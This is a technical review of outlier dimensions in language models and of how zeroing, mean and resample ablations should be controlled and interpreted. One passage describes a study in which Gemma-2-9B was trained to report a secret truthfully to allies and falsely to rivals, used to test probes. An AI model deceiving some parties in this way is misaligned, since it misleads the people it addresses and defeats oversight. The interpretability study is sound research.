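Suppose an outlier dimension has a mean of 20, varies by 1 in either direction, and has an unembedding entry of 0.25 for "the" and zero for another word. The mean raises the odds of "the" against the other word about 148-fold, and the variation changes those odds by up to 28%. The dimension would then hold both a large constant and a small but usable signal, and zeroing it would mostly measure the effect of removing the constant.

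Outlier values do vary to some extent with the input. When only Pythia's outliers were kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens across the passages. It would have predicted the same token every time if the outliers were exactly constant. OPT came much closer to predicting a single token, giving "I" for 46,181 passages. Macocco and colleagues also found that many individual outliers rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model predicts next, while most ordinary dimensions do not.

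Whether this variation helps is less clear. With only its outliers, Pythia predicted the correct word 4.7% of the time. The words "the" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers, so a model that always answered "the" would probably score 5% to 6%. OLMo2 scored 7.4%, which may be slightly better than any constant answer. But a signal too weak to predict words alone could still improve predictions when combined with the other dimensions, and only mean or resample ablation of the outliers would measure that.

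Pythia's training history suggests that a model can prefer frequent words without relying on outliers. After 500 training steps, Pythia had one outlier, and zeroing it changed nothing, yet the model already overpredicted words like "the", "that" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 8.7 at the end of training. Training apparently moved an existing preference into these dimensions. The final model relies on them to predict frequent words, while OPT and Gemma predict frequent words just as readily without relying on theirs.

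### Frequency and attention in BERT

Researchers had earlier linked outliers to word frequency, but they measured the frequency of the input token. Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and correlated the magnitude of the hidden state at dimensions 308 and 381 with each token's frequency in the pre-training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than for random dimensions, but a linear relationship with frequency still accounts for only about a quarter of the variance.

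Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with frequency in the middle layers, where zeroing it also does the most damage. Dimension 308 correlates with frequency in the early layers, but zeroing it does the most damage near the end, where the correlation is weak. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 resembles 381 and dimension 77 resembles 308.

These correlations show that the dimensions carry information about frequency. For dimension 381, the match between the layers also suggests that the model uses this information, though two curves across twelve layers can easily peak together for other reasons. Because the layers do not match for dimension 308, the late layers probably depend on it for something other than frequency.

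Puccetti and colleagues also looked at attention. BERT's attention maps, which have one row per query token and one column per attended token, often contain vertical stripes because nearly every token attends to the same few others. These are typically punctuation marks or the special markers at the start and end of a text. When the researchers zeroed both dimensions and ran the model on one example, the stripes in layer 10 vanished. In the intact model, on 1,500 Wikipedia sequences, tokens with larger values at these dimensions also tended to receive more attention in the middle layers, but the correlation was negative in some early and late layers.

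A constant could contribute to these stripes, and so could a variation. Consider only the part of an attention score in which coordinate $j$ of query token $t$ meets coordinate $j$ of attended token $i$. For some fixed weight $a$, it equals

$$a\,h_j(t)\,h_j(i)=a\big[m_j^2+m_j\,d_j(t)+m_j\,d_j(i)+d_j(t)\,d_j(i)\big].$$

The softmax compares different tokens $i$ for the same $t$, so the first two terms cancel. The term $m_j\,d_j(i)$ is the same for every query and produces a vertical stripe. The stripe depends on both parts of the coordinate, because the constant $m_j$ gives this term the same effect on all queries and the variation $d_j(i)$ distinguishes the token they attend to.

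With $a=1$, a mean of 2 and a separator token 1.5 above the mean, a typical query gives the separator a score 3 higher than an average token's, or about 20 times the attention. Zeroing the coordinate would remove this preference, but so would replacing it with its mean at every token, because then no token would stand out. The formula leaves out the other coordinates and BERT's explicit query biases, which can also produce stripes. But it shows how an outlier in BERT could carry content about which tokens are separators or common words and also serve a structural purpose by giving attention a default target. A correlation between the outlier's values and token frequency is consistent with both roles.

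The same researchers tried to establish a causal link by training three BERT-medium models from the same initialization on different versions of the training text. The first version had a separator after every sentence, the second had about a tenth as many separators, and the third kept all the separators but replaced many common tokens with random rare ones. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, the sentence-inference task, after zeroing the dimension whose removal does the most harm.

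| Training text | Intact | Worst outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Flattening the frequency distribution nearly removed the effect, which supports the proposed link. But making the separator much rarer more than doubled the damage, so the effect does not simply grow with the number of very common tokens. Each condition has only one training run, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the third model may depend less on its outliers partly because it is a worse model. The experiment tests why outliers arise but does not show what information a trained model uses from them.

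One result from Puccetti and colleagues seems to contradict Macocco and colleagues. On 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, BERT predicted frequent tokens more often when its outlier dimensions were zeroed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Where the dimensions are zeroed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer, which disrupts the processing of context throughout the network, and a model without usable context tends to predict common words. General damage would therefore also shift BERT's predictions toward frequent tokens, so this shift is much weaker evidence of what the dimensions do than the opposite shift in Pythia.

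### Position as the possible content

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) proposed that outliers carry positional information. In their copy of BERT-base, dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of 3.68 million token vectors. (They probably used a different release from the one with outliers at 308 and 381.) In RoBERTa, dimension 588 always held the largest value. Both models add a learned vector for each position to the input, and the same dimensions stand out in these position vectors. In BERT, dimension 557 stands out only at the first position, while in RoBERTa, dimension 588 is the largest entry at nearly every position from the fourth onwards.

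They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict a token's position in the sentence. They measured a dimension's contribution as the absolute value of its probe weight times its activation. The outliers contributed far more than the average dimension, and RoBERTa's dimension 588 contributed the most in every layer.

A coordinate can get a high contribution score even if it is constant and so cannot distinguish one token from another. The probe had no bias term, so a coordinate that is always large could serve as one. Early positions are more common than late ones because every sentence has a beginning and few are long, and the probe could use a constant coordinate to favour them. Luo and colleagues note that outlier values show "little variance across vectors", so this is a serious possibility. A better test would compare the probe's accuracy with and without the variation in that coordinate.

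They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. The standard model developed an outlier at dimension 81, which held the largest value in 82.6% of vectors. The model without position vectors had no outliers, but it also could not use word order, and its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the standard model. It may have lacked outliers because it had no position information to store, or because it learned so little of what normally leads to them.

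A further experiment by Luo and colleagues gives better evidence of what outliers do not hold. They let the intact models process a text, set the outliers to zero in the finished vectors, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. On SST-2, the film-review task, accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa. Similarity scores based on the zeroed vectors agreed better with human judgments, and the correlation on STS-B rose from 0.586 to 0.631 for BERT. A classifier trained on vectors without the outliers thus works without them, although BERT's own later layers, which were trained with the outliers, fail when they are removed. The sentiment of a review must be available in other dimensions too, although the models may have needed the outliers to compute it.

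### Large in similarity, modest in behaviour

A very large coordinate can distort measurements even if the model makes little use of it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, of random token pairs in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. In the final layer, dimension 667 averaged 180.0, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

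They recognized that a constant dimension could have this effect, so they also tested whether the top dimension drives the differences in similarity between pairs. They removed it and recalculated all the similarities. The new similarities explained 2.8% of the original variance in the final layer of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. From this, they inferred that a single dimension drives the variability in similarity.

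This does not follow, because an exactly constant dimension could produce the same result. Let two tokens share a constant coordinate $c$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of their other coordinates. If $c$ is much larger than the lengths of $a$ and $b$, then

$$\cos(u,v)\approx 1-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

With the constant coordinate included, all the differences in cosine similarity between pairs come from the other coordinates, but they reflect the distance between $a$ and $b$, which depends on the lengths of the two vectors. Cosine similarity without the constant does not depend on those lengths, so the two sets of similarities can disagree strongly even though the removed coordinate never varied. The finding that these dimensions correlate strongly with absolute position and punctuation is better evidence that their values vary.

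To measure effects on model behaviour, Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension in each of the last four layers and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after. Unlike accuracy, this measure reflects every change in the predictions. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's behaviour, though the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer.

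This result shows that a dimension's size is a poor predictor of its influence, but the large dimensions may still be important. The average dimension has 0.13% of the total effect, so one with 5% would have 38 times the average effect without dominating the total. The experimenters also zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, which in BERT does far less damage than zeroing it throughout the network.

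### Classifying from a single dimension

The most direct demonstration that an outlier can carry information about the text comes from fine-tuned models. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary GLUE tasks. They defined an outlier as a dimension whose variance across sentences is at least five times the average. A dimension that always equals 50 would not qualify, because its variance is zero.

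For each model, they classified inputs using only the dimension with the highest variance, predicting one label if its value was above a threshold and the other label otherwise. They used training data to choose the threshold and which label applied above it, then tested the rule on validation data. The table gives accuracy for the full model and for the single dimension, averaged over four runs. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

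| Model | SST-2, full → one dimension | QNLI, full → one dimension | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8 → 91.7 | 87.8 → 85.9 | 81.9 → 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 → 84.3 | 91.3 → 88.2 | 85.4 → 80.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5 → 92.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 | 84.7 → 75.0 |
| BERT | 91.9 → 77.6 | 90.1 → 69.7 | 83.6 → 69.4 |
| RoBERTa | 94.4 → 63.9 | 92.8 → 59.7 | 88.2 → 71.2 |

In GPT-2, the value of a single outlier dimension is almost enough to tell a positive film review from a negative one. A constant value could not separate them, so the dimension clearly carries information about the text. The average scores somewhat overstate how much, because always giving the more common answer already scores about 68% on MRPC, the paraphrase task, and several of the full models score close to chance on RTE, a small inference task.

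Dimensions other than the largest outlier also carry the information. When Rudman and colleagues applied the rule to every dimension, many did well on their own, and those with higher variance usually did better. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier performed almost as well on QNLI as the full model, with a relative loss of 0.56%, even though the largest one failed. Fine-tuning for a two-way decision pushes the sentences into two groups, and any dimension along which the groups separate can serve as a classifier. High variance may therefore result from that separation.

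The experiment does not show whether the model uses this information, because nobody changed the dimension and observed the model's answer. The model could rely on other dimensions that carry the same label. Rudman and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The model plausibly uses the dimension, since these vectors feed the final classifier. Replacing the dimension's value with its value from a sentence with the opposite label would show how much the answer depends on it.

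The result also concerns content that fine-tuning added. GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same dimensions before and after fine-tuning, but their means fell and their variances rose. The largest variance was about 3,512, a standard deviation of about 59. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much of an outlier dimension's value is constant and how much varies, so what Rudman and colleagues found in a sentiment classifier need not hold for the model before fine-tuning.

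### Competing explanations and untested replacements

Researchers still disagree about whether large dimensions hold content. Roh, Cho and Kim, in *Embracing Anisotropy*, propose that they are interpretable units that arise as a model specializes in different domains, and they identify "Domain-Critical Dimensions" by magnitude alone. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions contribute significantly more than others to performance on tasks without task-specific training, and uses this finding to train smaller models that more closely imitate the outliers of larger ones. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, argues instead that a few persistently large dimensions work together with normalization to rescale all the others.

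These accounts are compatible. A dimension that is larger in computer code than in prose carries information about the domain, and through the shared divisor it would also make every other coordinate smaller in code. That rescaling may help the model process code differently or may only be a side effect, depending on how later layers respond to the difference between the dimension's values in code and in prose. A larger contribution to performance doesn't show which is true, because a constant value can contribute as much as one that varies with the input.

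None of the five studies with detailed experiments compared setting an outlier to zero with setting it to its mean or a resampled value. Macocco, Puccetti, Luo, Timkey and their colleagues used zero, and Rudman and colleagues replaced nothing. We don't know how much of the 8.7-point loss in accuracy for Pythia's last layer would remain if each outlier were set to its mean instead of zero. The nearly constant push towards "the" suggests most of the loss would disappear. The outcome for BERT is harder to predict, because its attention stripes may depend on the outliers' mean values and their variation together.

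## Controls that separate lost content from an off-distribution failure

Testing three kinds of replacement value cannot explain every collapse, because even a well-chosen value can produce a hidden state that the later layers never received in training. To rule out this cause, an experimenter needs to know when such a state does damage and which further measurements would reveal it.

### Why swapping coordinates produces unnatural states

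Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states must sometimes produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take one state at $c+(r,0)$ and another at $c+(0,r)$, and combine the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter. The result is $c+(r,r)$, at a distance of

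$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=\sqrt{2}\,r\approx1.41\,r$$

from the centre. It lies outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has a natural value.

The general theorem covers any number of coordinates. Swaps always stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of natural coordinate values, because swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination. If the set is also convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

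The joint values of the two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B lie close to a sloping line instead of filling a box, so the theorem applies to them. But the theorem does not determine how far a swap moves a state or how often the resulting state falls outside the natural set, and real hidden states have no sharp boundary. The theorem is not needed to show that zeroing a coordinate that never comes near zero produces an unnatural state.

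### Harmless and pernicious departures

For Grant and colleagues, a departure from the natural distribution is harmless to a claim about the model's output if the output does not respond to it. Let $\psi$ be the computation from the edited layer to the output, and $X$ the set of natural states. The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that never affect the result:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\}.$$

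A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that stays inactive on natural states in a given context but influences behaviour after the intervention. A dormant change has no effect in the contexts the experimenter tested but alters behaviour in others.

Their example is a network with three ReLU units that chooses class A only when the units' sum is positive. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B state flips the answer to A. In one of the two cases, the flip comes entirely from a unit that no natural state activates, so the flip doesn't show that the network uses this difference to recognize class A.

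Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered state back into the region between natural class-A states. This removes the flip, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activity caused it. Their own numbers make this check doubtful. The projected state is the midpoint of the two natural class-A states, and the network scores that midpoint at exactly zero, so it does not assign it to class A either. The projection also removes the flip in the other case, where the only active unit is one that natural class-A states use. Mean ablation can have the same problem as the midpoint, because the network can treat an average of natural states differently from each of the states averaged.

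A collapse is never harmless in this sense, because the output has changed. But deleting information that the model needs would also change the output, so the definitions alone do not settle what caused the damage. Whether the unnatural state is harmful also depends on the claim being made. If someone claims only that a model fails when dimension 308 is set to zero, the unnatural state does not undermine that claim.

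### Measuring the later layers

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an experimenter can detect hidden pathways. Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary model work through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit stays inactive unless a signal in a later layer exceeds the highest value that signal reaches on any test prompt, so the model's normal answers don't change.

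The models had to choose a verb form or a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king. Liu and Chen altered the hidden state to make the model give the answer to a different prompt. When this worked, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer reverted, the intervention had produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

The table gives each detection method's range of AUROC over models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

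| Method | Pathway pushes units out of their natural range | Each unit stays within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the edited state from nearby natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later activity onto nearby natural states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often misleading, because successes through the wrong mechanism lay closer to those states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes change the decision. Clamping keeps later units within the range they have in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. It works well when the pathway drives single units out of range, though Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is partly by design, because clamping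 a normally silent planted unit switches it off. Clamping is unreliable when only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen studied interventions that produce the right answer, so applying their method to a collapse is an extrapolation. One could zero an outlier, clamp later activations to the range they have on ordinary text, and measure the loss again. The limits would be the same for every text, so clamping could not restore information about a particular one. If the loss returned to normal, the deleted information could not have been necessary. If it stayed high, the cause could be missing information or an unnatural combination of values that are each within range.

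Their version clamps only feed-forward units at the last token. Zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B changes the attention keys at the first token, so the experimenter would have to clamp keys as well.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. Those interventions did not include zeroing outliers, so this result gives little reassurance about that method. The same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed in range.

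### Matching the size of the disturbance

The fair control for zeroing coordinate $j$ moves the hidden state equally far without changing the outlier:

$$h'=h+|h_j|\,u,\qquad \lVert u\rVert=1,\quad u_j=0.$$

If a disturbance of the same size in another direction does as much damage as zeroing the outlier, there is nothing special about the outlier. If it does much less, the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the collapse. The outlier could still be a constant, since later weights can depend on a constant in one particular direction.

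A control that randomly changes the other coordinates by the same total length as zeroing is easy to carry out in BERT-base. The bias of dimension 381 in layer 11 is 1.234, and spreading a change of that length evenly over the other 767 coordinates moves each by only 0.045. The control works badly at the first token of LLaMA2-7B. Zeroing the two massive activations there moves the state by about 2,968, while all the other coordinates together have a length of only 32 if their root mean square is 0.5. A random change of equal length would overwhelm the values in those coordinates, yet it would turn the normalized vector by only 45 degrees, compared with 89 for zeroing. A better control makes the change after normalization and matches both the length of the vector and the angle.

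The choice of direction also matters, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and a purely random direction may be one that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. Earlier work had moved a state towards another activation, which also subtracts part of the original state. That subtraction shrinks an outlier's constant, whereas the constant cancels in the difference between two real activations.

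### Freezing the normalization scale

To find out whether the damage comes through the shared divisor, the experimenter can zero the outlier but divide the other coordinates by the divisor $s$ from the intact run:

$$\tilde h_i'=\gamma_i\,\frac{h_i'}{s}.$$

If the model recovers when the normalization scale is held constant, rescaling caused the collapse. If it still fails, the missing offset is enough to break it. This method is most exact at the final normalization, where the logits are a linear function of the layer outputs once the scale is constant, as McGrath and colleagues derive. Stolfo and colleagues used it to isolate the direct effect of single neurons. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the divisor as constant when computing gradients, because gradients otherwise underestimate components whose removal makes normalization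 amplify the rest.

The control matters far more for outliers than for most components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablating an attention head in the last layer reduces the length of the residual stream by around 5%, and zeroing tends to change that length more than other ablations do. In the worked example for LLaMA2-7B, zeroing two numbers makes the divisor 93 times smaller.

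The divisor from the intact run is computed with the outlier included, so it can carry some of the information that zeroing was supposed to delete. Using the average divisor of tokens in the same role avoids this. Freezing the divisor still does not separate the outlier's constant part from its variation, because both can act through the divisor or directly through the outlier's own value.

### Shrinking the outlier in steps

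An experimenter can also multiply the outlier by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0 and plot the loss at each step. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses a similar plot for whole hidden states. It moves each state towards another in 100 steps, records how far the predictions have shifted, and marks the step with the steepest change.

For massive activations, it is misleading to put the fraction removed on the horizontal axis. The table continues the example of the first token in LLaMA2-7B, again with an assumed root mean square of 0.5 for the other coordinates.

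| Share of both outliers removed | Larger outlier after RMSNorm | Ordinary coordinate of 0.5 after RMSNorm | Turn of the normalized vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.1 | 0.011 | 0° |
| 50% | 55.1 | 0.022 | 0.6° |
| 90% | 54.8 | 0.11 | 5.5° |
| 99% | 37.5 | 0.73 | 46.5° |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 89.4° |

Removing 90% of both outliers hardly changes their contribution to the next weights' input. The division alone could therefore keep the loss flat for most of the plot and make it rise sharply at the end. Plotting the loss against the angle removes this distortion.

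If the loss is flat over the range of values the outlier takes in real text and rises only beyond it, the damage comes from leaving that range. If the loss already rises within the range, later layers respond to ordinary differences in the outlier's size, which is a reason to look for content. Shrinking both values together leaves their ratio unchanged, so a flat curve does not rule out information in the ratio.

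It may be possible to shrink the massive activations where they arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced them in LLaMA-3.2-1B to coordinate 894 of the input to one early feed-forward network. At the first token of the paper's example, that coordinate was 8.8, while all the others were below 2 in magnitude. Random input vectors also produced massive activations when their largest value was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at either of two other positions shown, so the network can produce them without meaningful input.

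Mao and colleagues prove that when this coordinate is large, the output grows with its square and is almost entirely a multiple of one fixed column of weights. Halving the coordinate should then reduce all the massive activations to roughly a quarter of their size while keeping their ratios, unlike editing them one by one.

Recording intermediate effects as well as the loss can help identify which mechanism failed, since a higher loss shows only that something did. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports that the attention sink in Llama-3-8B disappeared when three massive-activation dimensions were held at fixed values. A measure of how much repeated attention can temporarily amplify differences between tokens rose from 1.4 to 7.4. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, which use LayerNorm, produced their sinks by other means.

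### Separating the constant from the variation

Position-matched replacement swaps the outlier dimension's value for a mean or a sample from tokens in the same role. This keeps the part of the value that is constant across texts and removes the information specific to a particular text. If the replacement does no harm, losing that information cannot have caused the collapse seen after zeroing.

The opposite edit subtracts the mean, replacing $h_j$ with $h_j-m_j$, which removes the constant and keeps the variation. Since $I(Z;h_j-m_j)=I(Z;h_j)$ for any property $Z$, this edit deletes no information about the text. A collapse after this edit would show that the model can fail without losing any information from that coordinate. Zeroing only the bias of a BERT dimension comes close to this experiment.

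### Swapping values and predicting the result

If a coordinate carries the information that the subject is plural to later layers, copying its value from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject should change the model's prediction from "is" to "are". A malfunctioning model is unlikely to make exactly this change and leave everything else intact, so the change is much stronger evidence against a general breakdown than a rise in loss is. The shift from frequent to rare words that Macocco and colleagues observed is similarly specific, but it came from zeroing, and a constant value can explain it.

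Even a successful prediction can mislead. Grant and colleagues describe a decision that depends on the sign of

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input and so always cancel. For the state $(1,1,1,1)$ the result is 1, and for $(3,3,-1,-1)$ it is −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives $1-3+1=-1$, which is the second state's answer. The swap looks like proof that $h_2$ determines the decision, although on natural inputs the pair has no effect on it. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would have exposed the error, so it is important to swap outliers jointly if they normally vary together.

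The risk grows when an algorithm searches for the direction to swap. In the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with planted pathways that push units out of range. Between 81% and 100% of the search's successes depended mostly on those pathways. A single outlier coordinate that the experimenter chose in advance carries less of this risk, because no search has optimized it to produce the right answer.

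### Checking that the information is gone

Zeroing a coordinate may leave the same information elsewhere in the hidden state. Training a probe on the altered states can test this. If the probe recovers the subject's grammatical number as accurately as before, zeroing did not erase that information from the state. Later layers might still have used only the zeroed coordinate to get it, so this result weakens the lost-content explanation but does not rule it out.

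A probe trained on intact states can fail on altered ones even if the information is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example of a misleading probe. Training rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for reporting a secret bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

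With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the first probe could have learned either. A probe with no information scores about 0.5. This probe's very low score was a sign that the information remained, since reversing its output would give 0.994.

A probe refitted for each condition can learn something that usually accompanies the property of interest instead of the property itself. On one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe and a probe carried over unchanged from another prompt both classified conversations with allies perfectly. On conversations with rivals, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. It is therefore worth reporting both kinds of probe, and training the refitted one on examples that separate the property from what usually accompanies it.

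### Stating the intervention as part of the claim

The result of an ablation is an average over inputs and over replacements, so a claim about it should specify both. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the quantity as

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{(x,i)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of 512 hidden units. When each of those units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks agreed in 99.0% of cases. At a 50% chance they agreed in 68.9%. The networks were the same in both tests, so a figure for their agreement means little without $\Pi$.

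For an outlier, $\Pi$ includes the layer, the tokens and the source of the replacement values. The claim "Dimension 381 is necessary" omits all three. Stating them prevents an experimenter from using a result from zeroing the dimension as evidence about replacement in general.

Asiaee also calculates how many trials a claim needs. Running $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ trials is enough to estimate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 trials, provided the experimenter fixes the number in advance. The paper gives other intervals for experimenters who check results as they come in and stop early. But statistical precision does not show that a score measures the right thing. Asiaee's simplest guarantees also require clipping unbounded scores. If the model collapses, clipping would discard useful evidence, because an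 extremely high loss can itself be a sign of malfunction.

### The guessing bound

A model with no information about a text can still assign equal probability to all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of $\ln V$ and a perplexity of $V$. Missing information therefore never forces perplexity above $V$. A model with a higher perplexity is assigning high probability to wrong tokens, which is a malfunction even if it has also lost information.

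When Owen and colleagues zeroed Mistral-7B's massive activations, its perplexity on WikiText rose to about 26 million. A uniform guess over the model's 32,768 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,768, so the model gave the correct token about 800 times less probability, on a geometric average, than a uniform guess would have. Gemma-7B, which has 256,000 tokens, reached $2.8\times10^{24}$, about $10^{19}$ times the perplexity of a uniform guess. Lost content alone cannot account for the collapse in either model.

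LLaMA2-7B reached a perplexity of 8,977, which is below its bound of 32,000, but it may still have malfunctioned. Suppose the loss is 2 at half the tokens and 16 at the other half. The average loss is 9 and the perplexity is about 8,100, yet at half the tokens the model does far worse than a uniform guess, whose loss would be 10.4. A model that only lacked information could have the same perplexity, so a value below the bound is compatible with either explanation.

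Predicting each token from its frequency in the test text, without using context, gives a perplexity of $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of those frequencies in natural-log units. This is a stricter bound than $V$, usually by a wide margin. A model whose perplexity exceeds $e^H$ has either malfunctioned or lost information about token frequencies as well.

To check how much information survives, one can also divide all the logits by a single number chosen on separate text to minimize the loss. This reduces overconfidence without adding information about the passage. If the perplexity then falls below $e^H$, the damaged model's predictions must still depend usefully on the context.

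### From results to a conclusion

Zero, position-matched mean and position-matched resample ablation all replace the dimension's value with one that does not depend on the current text, apart from the token's role. If any one of them does no harm, the model did not need the text-specific information that the ablation removed. "Harm" means a loss of performance clearly larger than the variation between runs. The table applies this rule to every combination of results.

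| Zero harms | Mean harms | Resample harms | Conclusion for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | It needs neither the constant nor the variation |
| Yes | No | No | It needs a value away from zero, but not the variation |
| Yes | No | Yes | It needs a value away from zero and not the variation, but values from other texts mislead or disrupt later layers |
| Yes | Yes | No | It does not need the variation, and the mean is probably an unnatural value |
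| Yes | Yes | Yes | It may need the variation, or all three replacements may disrupt later layers |
| No | Yes | Yes | It needs neither part, but both the mean and values from other texts mislead or disrupt later layers |
| No | Yes | No | It needs neither part, and the mean is probably an unnatural value |
| No | No | Yes | It needs neither part, but values from other texts mislead or disrupt later layers |

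When an ablation does no harm, a backup may have compensated for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different methods find the backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's conditional ranking scored at least 0.94 with all four replacement values tested. Experimenters who find no harm should therefore repeat the test with likely backups ablated too.

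Zero ablation alone always leaves four rows of the table open, and none of them establishes that the dimension carries content. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, accordingly treats damage from zeroing only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal". It prefers zero ablation partly because mean ablation often distinguished poorly between groups of heads. That may itself be a finding, since heads that differ under zero ablation but hardly differ under mean ablation may differ mainly in their constant output.

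Dimension 381 of BERT-base illustrates how to use the table. Zeroing it lowers MNLI accuracy from 84.5 to 73.2, so only the four rows that begin with "yes" remain possible. A rough estimate suggests that rescaling plays little part in BERT, so the main candidate causes are the missing offset and the missing variation. The published experiments do not include the other two replacements, so the outcomes that follow are hypothetical.

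Suppose accuracy stays near 84 when each token's value in dimension 381 is replaced with the mean for its role (start marker, separator, punctuation or ordinary word), and also when values are resampled within each role. The second row then applies, and differences between ordinary words in this dimension do not matter for MNLI. If using a single mean for all tokens lowered accuracy to 74, the model would depend on the differences between roles. This would fit the idea that the dimension helps attention find separators. A direct test would be to give an ordinary word a separator's value and check whether other tokens attend to that word more.

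If both role-matched replacements also lower accuracy to about 74, the fifth row applies and the cause is still open. Because the dimension's values correlate with token frequency, the natural next step is to swap the values of a common and a rare word, after predicting which word will gain attention. If attention shifts as predicted and the later layers stay within their natural range, the dimension probably carries content about frequency. If accuracy falls without that shift, the experiment doesn't support the frequency account, and the replacement values may have disrupted the later layers.
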